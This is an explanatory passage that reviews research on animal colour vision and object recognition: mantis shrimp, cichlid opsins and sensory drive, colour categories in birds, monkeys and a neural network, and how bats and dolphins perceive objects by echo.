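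Zaidi and colleagues suggested in 2014 that primates ultimately identify colours by a similar rule. Some cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond to only a narrow range of colours, much as a mantis shrimp's photoreceptors do. The researchers simulated 279 such cells from recordings of their responses to 45 colours, added random variation, and took the preferred colour of the most active cell as the brain's estimate. The estimates were fairly accurate, and they improved when the responses of cells with the same preference were averaged. With millions of such cells, a monkey could distinguish colours far more finely than twelve receptors allow.

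The simulation shows that the rule would work in monkeys, but not that their brains use it. If they do, they would apply it only after opponent channels had compared the cones' signals, whereas the mantis shrimp was thought to skip that step. The 2025 results weaken this contrast between the two animals and cast doubt on the shared rule. Even if both species compute colour with this rule, that does not show that they group the same colours together.

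### Shape before colour

Colour may matter less to a mantis shrimp than one might expect from its eyes. Patel, Khil and colleagues (2021), in *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color*, trained *N. oerstedii* in a Y-shaped maze to approach a red or green triangle or rectangle for food. During training, the other object differed in both shape and colour, so the animals could learn either cue. Of 78 animals, 20 learned the task well enough to be tested.

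The animals chose the trained target more often than chance when the two targets differed only in shape (p = 0.048), but not reliably when they differed only in colour (p = 0.35). The researchers then made the cues conflict, for example by offering a green triangle and a red rectangle to an animal trained on a red triangle. The animals tended to follow shape, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.054).

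The first two tests rest on about 20 choices each, so the evidence that shape takes priority is modest. Patel and colleagues note that one cue can prevent an animal from learning another, as when honeybees trained on a colour and an odour together fail to learn the colour. Captivity may also have affected the results, since training took at least a month in an indoor laboratory. If the preference is real, it would make sense underwater, where colours change with distance and depth but shapes do not. Two objects of the same shape might then seem alike to a mantis shrimp even when it can see that their colours differ.

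### Pigments that change with light

In *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026) examined 17 of the rhodopsins of the mantis shrimp *N. oerstedii*. Rhodopsins are visual pigments that form when an opsin binds a light-absorbing molecule. The researchers produced them in cultured human cells and measured which wavelengths the pigments absorbed or were activated by. Most absorbed best near 540 nanometres, but three peaked at 592, 607 and 615. Biologists had attributed the eye's far-red sensitivity to filters in front of green-absorbing pigments.

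The researchers calculated that the filters in the bottom tier of row 3 shift the peak of one red-absorbing rhodopsin to 687 nanometres, but leave only about 2.5 per cent of its sensitivity. That tier is probably useful only in bright daylight. In the middle tier of the same row, the peaks lie at 632 and 637 nanometres and nearly half the sensitivity remains, so this tier may suit dawn and dusk.

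Several tiers contain more than one rhodopsin, and four of the rhodopsins switch between two forms when they absorb light. One absorbs most strongly at 615 nanometres in its resting form and at 497 in its active form, and light near 497 returns it to the resting form. If this also happens in the living eye, a receptor's sensitivity depends partly on the light it has just received, and receptor spaces calculated from twelve fixed sensitivity curves are only approximations.

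Brouillon and colleagues credit the species with exceptional colour discrimination, but they tested only pigments, and the thresholds of 15 to 25 nanometres in *H. trispinosa* are evidence against this. The far-red receptors may instead help the animals judge rivals. The coloured spots that *N. oerstedii* displays on its striking limbs reflect up to 10 per cent of the light between 700 and 800 nanometres, though no behavioural experiment has yet shown that the animals use this light.

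## Fish eyes and the colour of the water

Underwater, the colour of the available light can change within a few metres of depth. In 1992 the biologist John Endler proposed that habitat conditions like this shape an animal's senses, signals and preferences together, a hypothesis called sensory drive. Where the water lets through mostly red light, selection should favour eyes that respond well to red. Females will then see red males more easily and may come to prefer them, so red markings should spread. Populations under different light should diverge in their eyes, their colours and their choice of mates. *Testing sensory drive speciation in cichlid fish* (Wright, van Eijk and colleagues, 2019) lists guppies, sticklebacks, killifish and surfperch among the fish that appear to fit this pattern.

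The most ambitious claim for sensory drive is that it can split one species into two. Much of the evidence comes from Lake Victoria in East Africa, which has more than 500 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else. Most of them probably evolved within the 15,000 years since the lake last refilled after drying out.

### How water filters light

Each metre of water removes a fixed fraction of the light at a given wavelength. The light left at depth *z* is

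I(z) = I₀e^(−kz)

where I₀ is the light just below the surface and *k* is the attenuation coefficient, which differs between wavelengths. Pure water absorbs red light more than blue, so clear lakes become bluer with depth. Dissolved plant matter and many suspended particles absorb mainly short wavelengths, so turbid lakes become more orange. Suppose *k* is 1.5 per metre for blue light and 0.5 for orange in a turbid lake. At one metre, 22 per cent of the blue light and 61 per cent of the orange remain. At three metres, 1 per cent of the blue and 22 per cent of the orange remain, so a fish there has about twenty times as much orange light as blue, if the two were equal at the surface.

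Lake Victoria is turbid, but some parts are much clearer than others. Wright, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Geographic variation in opsin expression does not align with opsin genotype*, compared five islands in the southeast of the lake. Near Luanso, the murkiest, a white disc lowered into the water vanished at about half a metre, while near Makobe it stayed visible beyond two metres. The researchers described the colour of the light with an orange ratio, the amount of light between 550 and 700 nanometres divided by the amount between 400 and 549. The ratio rose with depth at every island where they had measurements, and it was highest at Luanso.

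### Three ways to shift a receptor's peak

An opsin binds a light-absorbing molecule called the chromophore. As in primates, a few changed amino acids in the opsin can shift the pigment's absorption peak. Lake Victoria cichlids in the genus *Pundamilia* have two common versions of the long-wave opsin, which differ at only three amino acid positions. The pigment made with the H allele peaks at 559 nanometres, and the one made with the P allele peaks at 544.

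Fish can also change which opsin genes they express, and how much. African cichlids have genes for six cone opsins, ranging from ultraviolet to red, but usually express only three at a time. Replacing a blue opsin with a violet one moves a receptor's peak sensitivity much further than a few mutations would. *Visual Tuning May Boost African Cichlid Diversity* (Meadows, 2009) describes a comparison of cichlids from two lakes, in which Christopher Hofmann and colleagues estimated that changes in expression shift sensitivity by about 30 to 100 nanometres, and changes in the opsin's sequence by about 5 to 10. Cichlids have green and red opsins in the same class of paired cones, so a fish that makes more of one makes less of the other.

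Changing the chromophore shifts the wavelength a receptor absorbs best, even if the opsin stays the same. Fish make one chromophore from vitamin A1 and another from vitamin A2, and the A2 form absorbs longer wavelengths. Terai, Miyagi and colleagues (2017), in *Visual adaptation in Lake Victoria cichlid fishes*, combined the long-wave opsins of several cichlid species with each chromophore in the laboratory. The A2 form moved the peak by 31 to 53 nanometres, two to three times the difference between the H and P alleles. Freshwater fish can shift from A1 to A2 when they live in dim light, so two fish with identical opsin genes may have quite different receptors.

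### Blue males and red males

*Pundamilia pundamilia* and *Pundamilia nyererei* live around the same rocky islands in Lake Victoria. Male *P. pundamilia* are blue-grey, while male *P. nyererei* are red or orange on the back and yellow on the sides. Females of both species are a dull yellow-grey. The blue species stays in the shallows and the red species extends deeper, where little short-wavelength light remains. At Python Island, the blue fish live no deeper than 2 metres and the red fish live down to 5.

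Most of the blue fish carry the P allele and most of the red fish the H allele, whose pigment absorbs best at a longer wavelength. In behavioural tests, *P. nyererei* was more sensitive to red light and *P. pundamilia* to blue. Females of each species generally prefer males of their own colour. Ole Seehausen and colleagues argued from this evidence in 2008 that the two species formed by sensory drive. On their account, selection adapted the long-wave opsin to the light at each depth, females came to prefer the males they saw best, and interbreeding declined. The same association of depth, allele and male colour appeared at several islands, and parts of the genome unrelated to vision had also begun to differ between the blue and red fish.

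Luanso, which had the most turbid water, was an exception. Blue and red males there show no detectable genetic differentiation, and all the fish Wright and colleagues sampled there carried only the P allele. Discover's *Researchers Catch Lake Victoria Fish in the Act of Evolving* explains that in clear water the light changes gradually with depth, so blue and red fish keep to their own zones. In murky water the light changes so abruptly that the two meet and sometimes interbreed. Pollution that clouds the lake could therefore merge species that have only recently separated.

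Other cichlids also show selection on the long-wave opsin. *Divergent selection on opsins drives incipient speciation in Lake Victoria cichlids* (2006) reports that, in two genera, selection fixed opsins with different absorption at opposite ends of a light gradient. These results are good evidence that the pigments adapted to the light, but weaker evidence that the pigments changed the females' preferences. Trevor Price, who studies the evolution of bird colours, told The Scientist that more evidence was needed to show that female colour vision drives speciation.

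Price's objection matters because natural selection on vision can most easily divide a population if the same genes also affect mate choice. If an opsin allele changes both how well a female finds food and which males she prefers, fish adapted to the same depth will tend to mate with each other. If separate genes control preference, interbreeding keeps breaking up the combinations of vision and preference genes, and a split is much harder to maintain.

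The islands are also not fully independent cases. Genetic evidence suggests that *P. pundamilia* colonised the Mwanza Gulf, an arm of the lake, and later interbred with *P. nyererei*. Within the past 500 years, new blue and red species emerged there, including those at Python and Kissenda islands, carrying the same opsin alleles as the older pair. Selection therefore seems to have sorted existing alleles by depth more than once.

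### Opsin expression on five islands

If sensory drive has tuned the whole visual system, opsin expression should follow the same pattern as the opsin genes, with the red species expressing more of the long-wave opsin at every island. In the island study, Wright and colleagues tested this in 112 wild males by measuring messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, for four cone opsins in each retina.

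The pattern reversed between clear and turbid water. At Python and Kissenda, the murkier sites, the blue species expressed more of the long-wave opsin than the red species, though at Kissenda the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At Makobe, which has the clearest water, the blue species expressed more green opsin and the red species tended to express more of the long-wave opsin. The orange ratio at each fish's depth did not predict how much long-wave or green opsin it expressed. The violet opsin did fit expectations, since only fish from Makobe, where more short-wavelength light gets through, expressed much of it.

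Wright and colleagues then calculated whether each population's eyes captured more light in its home water than the eyes of fish from other islands would there. They used quantum catch, which is the light a pigment absorbs, summed over wavelengths as in the receptor-noise-limited model and then multiplied by the opsin's share of total expression.

Differences in gene expression can cancel the advantage of having a pigment better suited to the light. As an invented example, suppose deep water supplies 30 units of light at 540 nanometres and 70 at 600. A P pigment that absorbs all of the first and half of the second catches 65 units, while an H pigment that absorbs 90 per cent of the first and 65 per cent of the second catches 72.5. If the long-wave opsin makes up 80 per cent of expression in the P fish but 70 per cent in the H fish, the catches become 52 and about 51, so the P fish catches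 slightly more light.

In the real calculation, residents caught significantly more light than hypothetical immigrants in only 1 of 18 comparisons. This is evidence against the idea that each population's combination of genes and expression maximises the light it captures, and weaker evidence against adaptation in general. The researchers assumed an A1 chromophore throughout because no one had measured which one *Pundamilia* uses, and an A2 pigment would have a very different absorption peak. Total light captured is also a crude measure of vision, because a fish that captures more light may still be worse at telling a male or a food item from its background.

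### Raising fish in shallow and deep light

To test whether vision affects mate choice, Wright and colleagues reared young fish of both species and their hybrids under lamps that imitated the shallow or deep water at Python Island. They removed the eggs from the mothers' mouths after about six days to limit learning from the mother. In an earlier experiment with these fish, females raised in shallow light preferred blue males, and those raised in deep light tended to prefer red ones.

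Each female could approach a blue male and a red male behind clear barriers. Her preference score was the share of the red male's courtship displays she responded to positively, minus the same share for the blue male. Scores could range from −1 to 1. A female who responded positively to 8 of the red male's 10 displays and 5 of the blue male's 10 would score 0.3.

Fish reared in deep-water light expressed more of the long-wave opsin in their eyes and less of the blue one. But in the 25 females measured for both opsin expression and mate preference, expression did not explain preference. When each female's scores were averaged, those with more long-wave opsin tended to prefer red males, though the tendency was weak and not significant. It also cannot explain why the species differ, because the blue species expresses more of this opsin at Python Island. The sample was small, and females' choices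 were barely consistent between trials.

The opsin gene was a somewhat better predictor. Among 77 females, those with two H alleles preferred red males and those with two P alleles preferred blue males, but only in shallow-type light and for only one of the two courtship displays analysed. The preferences were small, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.0004 to 0.18 for the H females and −0.12 to −0.007 for the P females.

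All twelve females with two H alleles belonged to the red species, so other genes could be responsible. The researchers argue against this because species identity did not produce the same significant interaction with light. But a non-significant result does not show that species identity has no effect, and the experiment was not designed to separate its effect from that of the alleles. Wright and colleagues say their results are consistent with a role for vision in mate choice but do not demonstrate it.

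Work on the same laboratory population provides clearer evidence that light affects survival. Fish raised under the other species' light had about 40 per cent lower survival at twelve months. This supports the idea that each species is adapted to the light at its own depth, but does not show that the opsins are responsible, since light can also affect growth, stress and behaviour.

### Fish from sand and mud

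Lake Victoria's sandy and muddy bottoms extend continuously from the shore into deep water. Terai and colleagues studied ten cichlid species from these bottoms, at depths from near the surface to 70 metres. They compared eight opsin genes and found species-specific alleles in only two, the long-wave cone opsin and the rod opsin. In 219 fish, each species had one predominant allele of each of these two genes, and species at similar depths tended to have the same one.

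In deep water where light between 540 and 600 nanometres dominates, some species had rod pigments that peaked at 511 or 515 nanometres with the A1 chromophore, compared with about 503 nanometres in shallower species. In the clear lakes Tanganyika and Malawi, the rod pigments of deep-water cichlids had instead shifted 11 to 14 nanometres towards blue, through the same amino acid change in several lineages. These opposite shifts are strong evidence that rod pigments are tuned to the available light, because the depths are similar but the colour of the deep water differs.

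The long-wave cone opsin peaks at a shorter wavelength in the deepest species than in shallow ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in *Pundamilia*, where the deeper-living species has the allele with the longer peak. The most common deep-water allele peaks at 537 nanometres with the A1 chromophore, just outside the band of dominant light, and at 568 nanometres with A2, near the middle of the band. Terai and colleagues therefore suggest that the deep-water pigments adapted in combination with A2. They have not measured which chromophore the deep species use, but they estimated from older data on laboratory fish that 30 to 100 per cent of the long-wave pigment in other Lake Victoria cichlids contains A2.

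Tests on the DNA around the gene indicate that selection rather than chance caused most of the differences between long-wave alleles. For the main deep-water allele, the test was inconclusive because the surrounding DNA varied too little. The A2 explanation is plausible, but until someone measures the chromophore in wild deep-water fish, it is unclear whether the peaks match the light well.

### The light and the task

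If fish eyes adapt only to the available light, species that live at the same depth in the same water should have similar receptors, whatever they eat. If eyes adapt to a task, the receptors of these species should differ according to what each needs to tell apart. Only adaptation to a task supports the strong form of the local-tuning view, and most of the Lake Victoria evidence concerns light. Even in sensory drive, the preference for red or blue males may be a by-product of eyes that adapted to the water, rather than a sign that the eyes evolved to distinguish males.

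Adapting to light may still change how alike colours look. The green opsin in *Pundamilia* peaks at 528 nanometres, 16 nanometres below the peak for the P allele and 31 below the peak for the H allele. As in the capuchins, wider spacing should make reds and greens easier to tell apart, so two reddish males might look more alike to a P female than to an H female. However, the experiments on *Pundamilia* measured sensitivity and preference, not how well the fish distinguish similar colours.

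The light a fish lives in and the tasks it uses vision for often change together. In Lake Masoko, a crater lake in East Africa, one cichlid species is splitting into a shallow-water form and a deep-water form. *Rapid Divergence of Visual Systems and Signaling Traits to Contrasting Light Regimes* (2025) reports that their visual systems have diverged quickly. But the two forms live in different habitats and probably find different food, so the divergence alone does not show whether light or task caused it.

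Smith, van Staaden and Carleton (2012) argue in *An Evaluation of the Role of Sensory Drive* that sensory drive is implausible in the clear water of Lake Malawi. Light along the species-rich shores is bright and covers a broad spectrum, so it hardly constrains vision, yet the fish vary greatly in their visual sensitivity and courtship. Hofmann's comparison suggests that diet explains some of this variation. Among 56 kinds of Malawi cichlid, those that eat other fish generally expressed more long-wave opsins, while those that eat plankton and algae expressed more short-wave ones. Ultraviolet sensitivity is known to help fish catch tiny floating animals. In Lake Victoria, all 11 kinds expressed the red opsin and none expressed the ultraviolet one, and fish from clearer water expressed more of the violet opsin.

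The Malawi pattern is the better evidence for tuning to a task, but it is a correlation across species, and related species may have inherited both their diet and their opsins from a common ancestor. It also concerns which wavelengths the fish detect well. A fish needs contrast in one part of the spectrum to detect plankton against bright water, and it could gain that contrast without getting better at distinguishing colours.

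## Whether animals without language sort colours into categories

People can distinguish at least a thousand colours but usually describe them with a few words, such as red, orange and green. These categories may affect perception as well as speech. In categorical perception, two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary are easier to tell apart than two equally different stimuli on the same side. If animals without language perceive colours this way, colour categories do not depend on names.

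Suppose three colours, A, B and C, run from orange to red, and B is equally far from A and C in an animal's colour space. A researcher trains the animal to go left when it sees A and right when it sees C, then shows it B. If it goes right, it has sorted B with C. This is weak evidence of a category, because the animal had only two options and the researcher chose both. To show categorical perception, the researcher has to test how well the animal tells apart each neighbouring pair. If it tells A from B in 70 per cent of trials but B from C in only 45, a boundary probably lies between A and B. If it succeeds in about 55 per cent of trials with either pair, it can sort colours when trained to but does not perceive them categorically. The test works only if the two distances really are equal for the animal, and much of the dispute over animal colour categories is about whether they are.

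### Pigeons, chicks and goldfish

*Color-naming functions for the pigeon* (Wright and Cumming, 1971) reports a matching-to-sample experiment on colour categories. Six pigeons saw a light on a centre key and learned to peck the side key with the same wavelength. On occasional test trials, the centre key showed a new wavelength, and the researchers recorded which training colour the birds chose. The birds switched from one training colour to the next at 540 and 595 nanometres. A second experiment with different training wavelengths gave the same two switching points.

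If the pigeons had simply picked the training colour nearest in wavelength, the switching points would have moved with the training colours, from 530 nanometres for a bird trained on 500 and 560 to 550 for one trained on 520 and 580. In a third experiment, Wright and Cumming trained birds on 540 and 595 nanometres. The birds learned relatively slowly, as one would expect if those wavelengths lie on boundaries and don't clearly belong to either colour category.

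The pigeon's receptors may explain these results. *The Colour Vision of the Pigeon*, a thesis that measured the smallest wavelength difference pigeons notice, reports that they discriminate best at 595, 530 and 460 nanometres. The first two are close to the switching points. Like honeybees, pigeons may discriminate best where a small change in wavelength most alters the balance between receptors. Equal steps in wavelength then differ in size in the pigeon's similarity space, and the birds may switch where the steps are largest.

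Stable borders are also weaker evidence of colour categories than they seem. Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026), in *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, gave people a version of the pigeon task, in which they struck approaching cubes with whichever of two coloured sabers matched better. When the researchers shifted the range of colours, the border between the two responses moved part of the way with it, even when the colours contained no category boundary. A border that moves less than the training colours therefore need not mark a category. The pigeons' borders did not move, which is still better evidence of categories than a partial shift would be.

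Aizenman and colleagues list chicks and goldfish among the animals that appear to have stable colour boundaries. Such studies indicate that animals group colours, but not all of them include the test of neighbouring colour pairs needed to show categorical perception.

### Zebra finches and the colour of the beak

Male zebra finches' beaks range from light orange to dark red. Males with redder beaks tend to have stronger immune responses, and females prefer red beaks to orange ones. In *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, Caves, Green and colleagues (2018) tested whether females perceive this range categorically. They chose eight coloured papers spanning the range, numbered 1 to 8, and used the receptor-noise-limited model to check that neighbouring colours were about equally far apart, on average 3.6 discrimination thresholds. The room's lighting contained almost no ultraviolet,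 so the birds' ultraviolet-sensitive cones contributed little.

Each of 26 females faced a tray on which six discs covered some of the wells. Four discs were a single colour, and two combined both colours being compared. Only the two-coloured discs hid seeds during training, so the birds learned to look for discs with two colours rather than for any particular colour. A bird passed a trial if it flipped both two-coloured discs before any other. A bird that could not see the difference between the two halves would pass only by chance, once in 15 trials.

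The researchers first compared the colours at each end of the range, 1 and 8, with all the others. Birds passed more often as the colours became more different, but from both ends the largest increase came between colours 5 and 6. Crossing that boundary raised the pass rate here as much as adding 10.5 thresholds of distance, or about three colour steps. When the researchers then compared pairs two steps apart, the pass rate was 26 percentage points higher for pairs that crossed the boundary than for pairs that did not.

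Brightness may have confounded the results, because the papers, like real beaks, differed in brightness as well as hue. Price and colleagues objected in 2019 that differences in brightness closely predicted the results. Caves and colleagues replied that two comparisons do not fit this explanation. Colours 5 and 7 differ about twice as much in brightness as 4 and 6, yet birds passed both comparisons about equally often. Colours 6 and 8 differ in brightness about as much as 4 and 6 do, but birds did no better with them than with pairs of nearly equal brightness. Brightness therefore does not fully explain the boundary, though it may contribute to it.

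### A finch without a red beak

The Bengalese finch, a domesticated relative of the zebra finch, is black, brown and white, so it is unlikely to use orange or red as a signal. Caves, Green and colleagues gave ten females the same task (*Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, 2020). The largest jump came between colours 3 and 4 when the researchers started from colour 1, but between 6 and 5 when they started from colour 8. A category boundary should appear in the same place whichever end they started from. Differences in brightness predicted the Bengalese finches' choices better than the 5–6 boundary did.

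The smaller sample probably does not explain the difference between the species. When the researchers drew ten birds at random from the 26 zebra finches, the step from 5 to 6 had the largest effect in 994 of 1,000 draws. They also used a separate set of colours to predict, from hue and brightness alone, how often each species should pass. Zebra finches passed less often than predicted on 9 of 13 comparisons within a category and more often than predicted on 11 of 12 that crossed the boundary. Categorisation therefore seems both to make colours within a category harder for them to tell apart and to make colours on opposite sides of the boundary easier to tell apart.

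Caves and colleagues consider this consistent with categorical perception that evolved for reading signals, but they compared only two species. Zebra finches also have a category boundary among colours that have no known signalling function for them. Zipple, Caves and colleagues tested 17 of the same females with seven colours from blue to green (*Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges*, 2019). The birds distinguished colours one step apart 24 percentage points more often when the pair crossed a boundary between colours 2 and 3. The colours were all about equally bright, so brightness cannot explain this result. The birds distinguished colours within a blue–green category better than colours within an orange–red one, so selection on signals may have strengthened the beak categories without creating the tendency to form them.

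### Baboons and macaques

Old World monkeys have nearly the same cones as people, so any difference between their colour categories and those of people is unlikely to come from the eyes. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reviews three earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, macaques seemed to have the same categories as human adults, but the test colours were easier to compare when they came from different categories than when they came from the same one. In another, people showed a boundary between blue and green and baboons did not, but the study covered only a limited range of colours, and within every language, speakers vary in how they divide blue from green. The third, on memory for colours, found different patterns in two macaques.

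Garside and colleagues tested four male macaques on a full circle of 64 hues, equal in lightness and saturation. A monkey saw a coloured disc for three quarters of a second and then, after a gap of up to 0.9 seconds, saw four discs. One of the four always matched the first disc exactly, and the monkey received a drink only if it looked at that one. The four animals completed 209,456 trials.

The evidence for categories comes from the monkeys' mistakes. If a monkey has a category centred on one green, its wrong choices should tend to be closer to that green than the colour it saw was. An analysis that researchers had used on people found that all four monkeys' errors seemed to drift towards two regions, one peach and one teal. The same method finds about four such regions in English speakers: pink, orange, green and blue.

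### Telling a category from an uneven colour space

A monkey's errors can drift in one direction even if it has no colour categories. Suppose hue Q lies between P and R on the hue circle, and in 100 trials a monkey mistakes Q for P 20 times and for R 5 times, so its errors drift towards P. If it mistakes P for Q only 8 times in 100, the asymmetry is what one would expect if P is nearer the centre of a category. If it also mistakes P for Q 20 times in 100, the two hues are probably just closer together in the monkey's similarity space than on the experimenter's hue circle. The analysis that produced the peach and teal regions uses only the average drift, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

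Garside and colleagues therefore compared three models of the errors. In the baseline model, each hue resembles its neighbours to the same degree all round the circle. The category model lets the remembered colour shift towards a category centre. The uneven-space model keeps the remembered colour in place but lets the distances between neighbouring hues vary. Both add 64 adjustable numbers to the baseline, one per hue, so neither can fit better than the other just by being more flexible. On the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, the baseline scored 199,397, the category model 198,005 and the uneven-space model 196,792. This suggests that the monkeys' shared drift towards peach and teal probably came from an uneven space.

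One monkey had a true category for pea green, where its errors were asymmetric. This makes the negative result for the group more convincing, because it shows that the task can detect a category. It also shows that a monkey can form a colour category without language. This monkey had a small lesion in its visual cortex, so the researchers showed it every colour in the unaffected half of its visual field.

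For people, the result reversed. In data from an earlier study, the category model scored 74,864, the uneven-space model 75,585 and the baseline 76,563 (lower is better). Both effects seem to be present in people, but categories explain more. The people in that study matched colours to a continuous ring and received no rewards for exact matches. Garside and colleagues also gave people the monkeys' four-choice version online, and the results followed the same pattern. They collected too little data per person for a full analysis, so the comparison between species still relies partly on different tasks.

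This objection also applies to the finches. Both kinds of finch trial measured whether a bird noticed a difference between two colours, and no bird sorted colours into groups. If the receptor-noise-limited model underestimates the distance between colours 5 and 6, the uneven spacing could produce the same results as a category boundary. The Bengalese finch results make a receptor-based error unlikely, because the two species probably have similar receptors, though nobody has measured the Bengalese finch's. The unevenness could still arise later, in the zebra finch's brain, and these experiments could not distinguish that from a category.

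### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, applied the pigeon experiment's logic to an artificial neural network. The network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, and nobody had trained it to name colours. The researchers kept everything it had learned except the final layer, which they replaced with a new one. They trained this layer to sort images of coloured words into a few narrow bands of hue, then tested it on all the other hues. They repeated this many times, moving the bands a little each time.

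The borders between the network's responses mostly stayed in place, dividing the hue circle into about seven categories. A second method, which searched for the borders that made colours quickest to learn, gave nearly the same ones, except between green and turquoise. Ten people who matched colours to seven discs in a similar task also had largely stable borders, in roughly the same places as the network's. For both the people and the network, the categories were narrow from red to yellow and broadest in green.

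To test whether the photographs alone had produced the categories, the researchers trained a network of the same design on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network had some stable colour borders, but they did not divide the hues as people do. Learning to recognise objects therefore contributed to the human-like categories, probably because colour helps to identify many objects. But grouping the colours in the photographs by similarity also reproduced some of the borders, so the photographs had some influence.

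The network shows that colour categories like ours can develop without any need to communicate about colour, but not that people acquire them this way. People chose the 1,000 kinds of object, and the photographs record colour in three channels designed for human eyes. Macaques also recognise objects but showed no shared colour categories, so object recognition may not be enough to produce them in a primate. However, the network experiment tested for stable borders between categories, which need not produce the asymmetric errors that Garside and colleagues looked for in macaques.

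### Receptors, signals and language

The best evidence that receptors contribute to colour categories comes from the division between warm and cool colours. In many languages, a colour word rarely covers both. In *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, Xiao, Kavanau and colleagues (2011) calculated how strongly the two longer-wave cone types respond to each of 320 colour chips that speakers of many languages had named. Which of the two responded more, relative to a grey chip, predicted whether a chip was warm or cool in 95 per cent of cases. The opponent channel that involves the short-wave cones predicted this in only 61 per cent. Activity in small patches of macaque visual cortex divided colours in the same way.

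Receptors cannot be the whole explanation, because macaques share this division but not people's categories. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* also cites measurements showing no correlation between human thresholds around a hue circle and category boundaries. Zebra finches with more carotenoid in the oil droplets of their cones were better at distinguishing colours across the orange–red boundary, but the amount of carotenoid accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation between birds.

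The main evidence for ecological signals is the difference between the two finches, but the blue–green boundary complicates that comparison. The difference may also not result from selection. Young zebra finches respond differently to beak colour if researchers have altered the colour of their parents' beaks, so growing up among red beaks might create the category. Raising Bengalese finches among red-beaked birds would test this. It is also unknown whether the category affects which males a female chooses.

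Language could explain why people agree on colour categories and macaques do not. Evidence from infants and one patient makes it unlikely that language creates categories from nothing. Infants pay more attention to colour changes that cross a category boundary, though Garside and colleagues note that the infants tested were at least several months old and already exposed to their culture. de Vries and colleagues cite a patient who had trouble naming colours but could still sort them into categories, though he may have learned those categories before his language was impaired.

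Garside and colleagues suggest that people and monkeys share a capacity to form colour categories, and that language leads a whole group to hold the same ones. Their experiment did not manipulate language, and people and macaques differ in many other ways, so it could not isolate the effect of language. They propose testing whether a group's shared categories change when different colours become important to it. If a colony of monkeys came to agree on a category because one range of colours consistently signalled food, that would show that shared experience can produce agreement without words.

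## Bats and dolphins: recognising objects by echo

Dolphins and many bats find objects by echolocation, making brief sounds and listening to the echoes. Echoes carry no information about colour, so balls that differ only in colour sound the same. They can carry information that light does not, such as whether a sealed pipe contains air or water. An animal's similarity space is therefore different for echolocation than for vision. Bats and dolphins can also see, so researchers can test whether an animal recognises by sight an object it has met only by echo. If it does, the two senses must share some information about the object.

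### What an echo carries

The delay between a bat's call and its echo grows by a millisecond for every 17 centimetres between bat and object, according to Beetz and Hechavarría (2022) in *Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats*. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second in air and has to cover the distance twice.

The strength of an echo depends on the object's size. If one object is a copy of another at 1.5 times the size, each of its surfaces has 2.25 times the area. By the rule that Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues (2007) used in *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, each reflection then has 2.25 times the amplitude. The copy is also deeper, so its reflections spread over 1.5 times as long. A bat cannot judge size from loudness alone, because an echo is also louder when the object is closer or the call is louder.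 It can allow for both, since it controls its own call and can work out the distance from the echo's delay.

Information about shape comes from interference between reflections. Suppose a bat calls at an object with two flat surfaces, one 1 centimetre behind the other. Sound from the rear surface travels 2 centimetres further and arrives 0.02/343 seconds later, or about 58 microseconds. The call lasts much longer than that, so the two echoes overlap. At some frequencies the second echo lags by half a cycle, or one and a half, or two and a half, and the peaks of one echo meet the troughs of the other. If the delay is τ, the echoes cancel at

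f = (k + ½)/τ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …

A delay τ of 58 microseconds between the two echoes leaves gaps in the spectrum, called notches, at about 9, 26, 43, 60 and 77 kilohertz, and so on. The notches are 1/τ, or about 17 kilohertz, apart. The pale spear-nosed bat, *Phyllostomus discolor*, calls between 40 and 90 kilohertz, so it would hear the notches at about 43, 60 and 77. If the surfaces were 2 centimetres apart, the notches would be only 8.6 kilohertz apart.

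Sound travels about four and a half times as fast in water as in air, so the same two surfaces would return echoes to a dolphin about 13 microseconds apart, with spectral notches 76 kilohertz apart. The dolphin's click would contain only one or two of these notches, so the same object returns quite different sounds to a bat and a dolphin.

A bat's outer ear also adds notches to the echo's spectrum, and their frequency rises with the height of the source. Big brown bats use these notches to judge elevation. A bat therefore has to separate notches made by its ear from those made by the object. Bats might also trace an object's outline by aiming calls along its edges, because the echo delay jumps when the beam passes an edge and hits the background. Beetz and Hechavarría consider this idea well supported in theory, but say it is unclear whether bats do it.

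### Objects that look alike and objects that sound alike

How much sound a surface reflects depends on the materials that meet there. Each material has an impedance Z, its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. At a flat boundary, the reflected share of the sound pressure is

R = (Z₂ − Z₁)/(Z₂ + Z₁)

*Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation* (Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues, 2021) uses Z values of about 1.56 million for seawater and 2.99 million for PVC plastic. These give an R of about 0.31, so most of the sound enters the plastic. Air has a very low impedance, so a boundary between plastic and air reflects almost all the sound. An air-filled PVC pipe and a water-filled one therefore sound very different to a dolphin, though they look identical. In the paper's simulation, the air-filled pipe returned about 350 times as much energy.

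Objects that look different can also return similar echoes. Wei and colleagues simulated a thin air-filled pipe wrapped in foam to the same width as the bare one. A person can easily see the difference between foam and plastic, but the two echoes had the same energy and similar spectra. Smooth surfaces can mislead bats more seriously, because a call that hits a smooth wall at an angle reflects away from the bat, and the wall can sound like open space. *Discrimination of object information by bat echolocation deciphered from acoustic simulations* (Teshima, Mogi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that bats collide with such acoustic mirrors.

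Echoes from one object at different angles can differ more than echoes from two different objects. An echolocating animal that grouped echoes by raw similarity would often put echoes from the same object in different groups.

### Recognising a shape at any size

Firzlaff and colleagues used simulated echoes to test whether bats recognise an object when its size changes. A pale spear-nosed bat sat at the top of a Y-shaped maze while a microphone recorded its calls. A computer combined each call with the reflections that a particular object would produce and played the result back 7.5 milliseconds later, as if from an object 127 centimetres away. The two simulated objects each had twelve reflecting points at random depths. The bats earned banana pulp by crawling into one arm for one object and into the other arm for the other. Three of the five bats learned the task.

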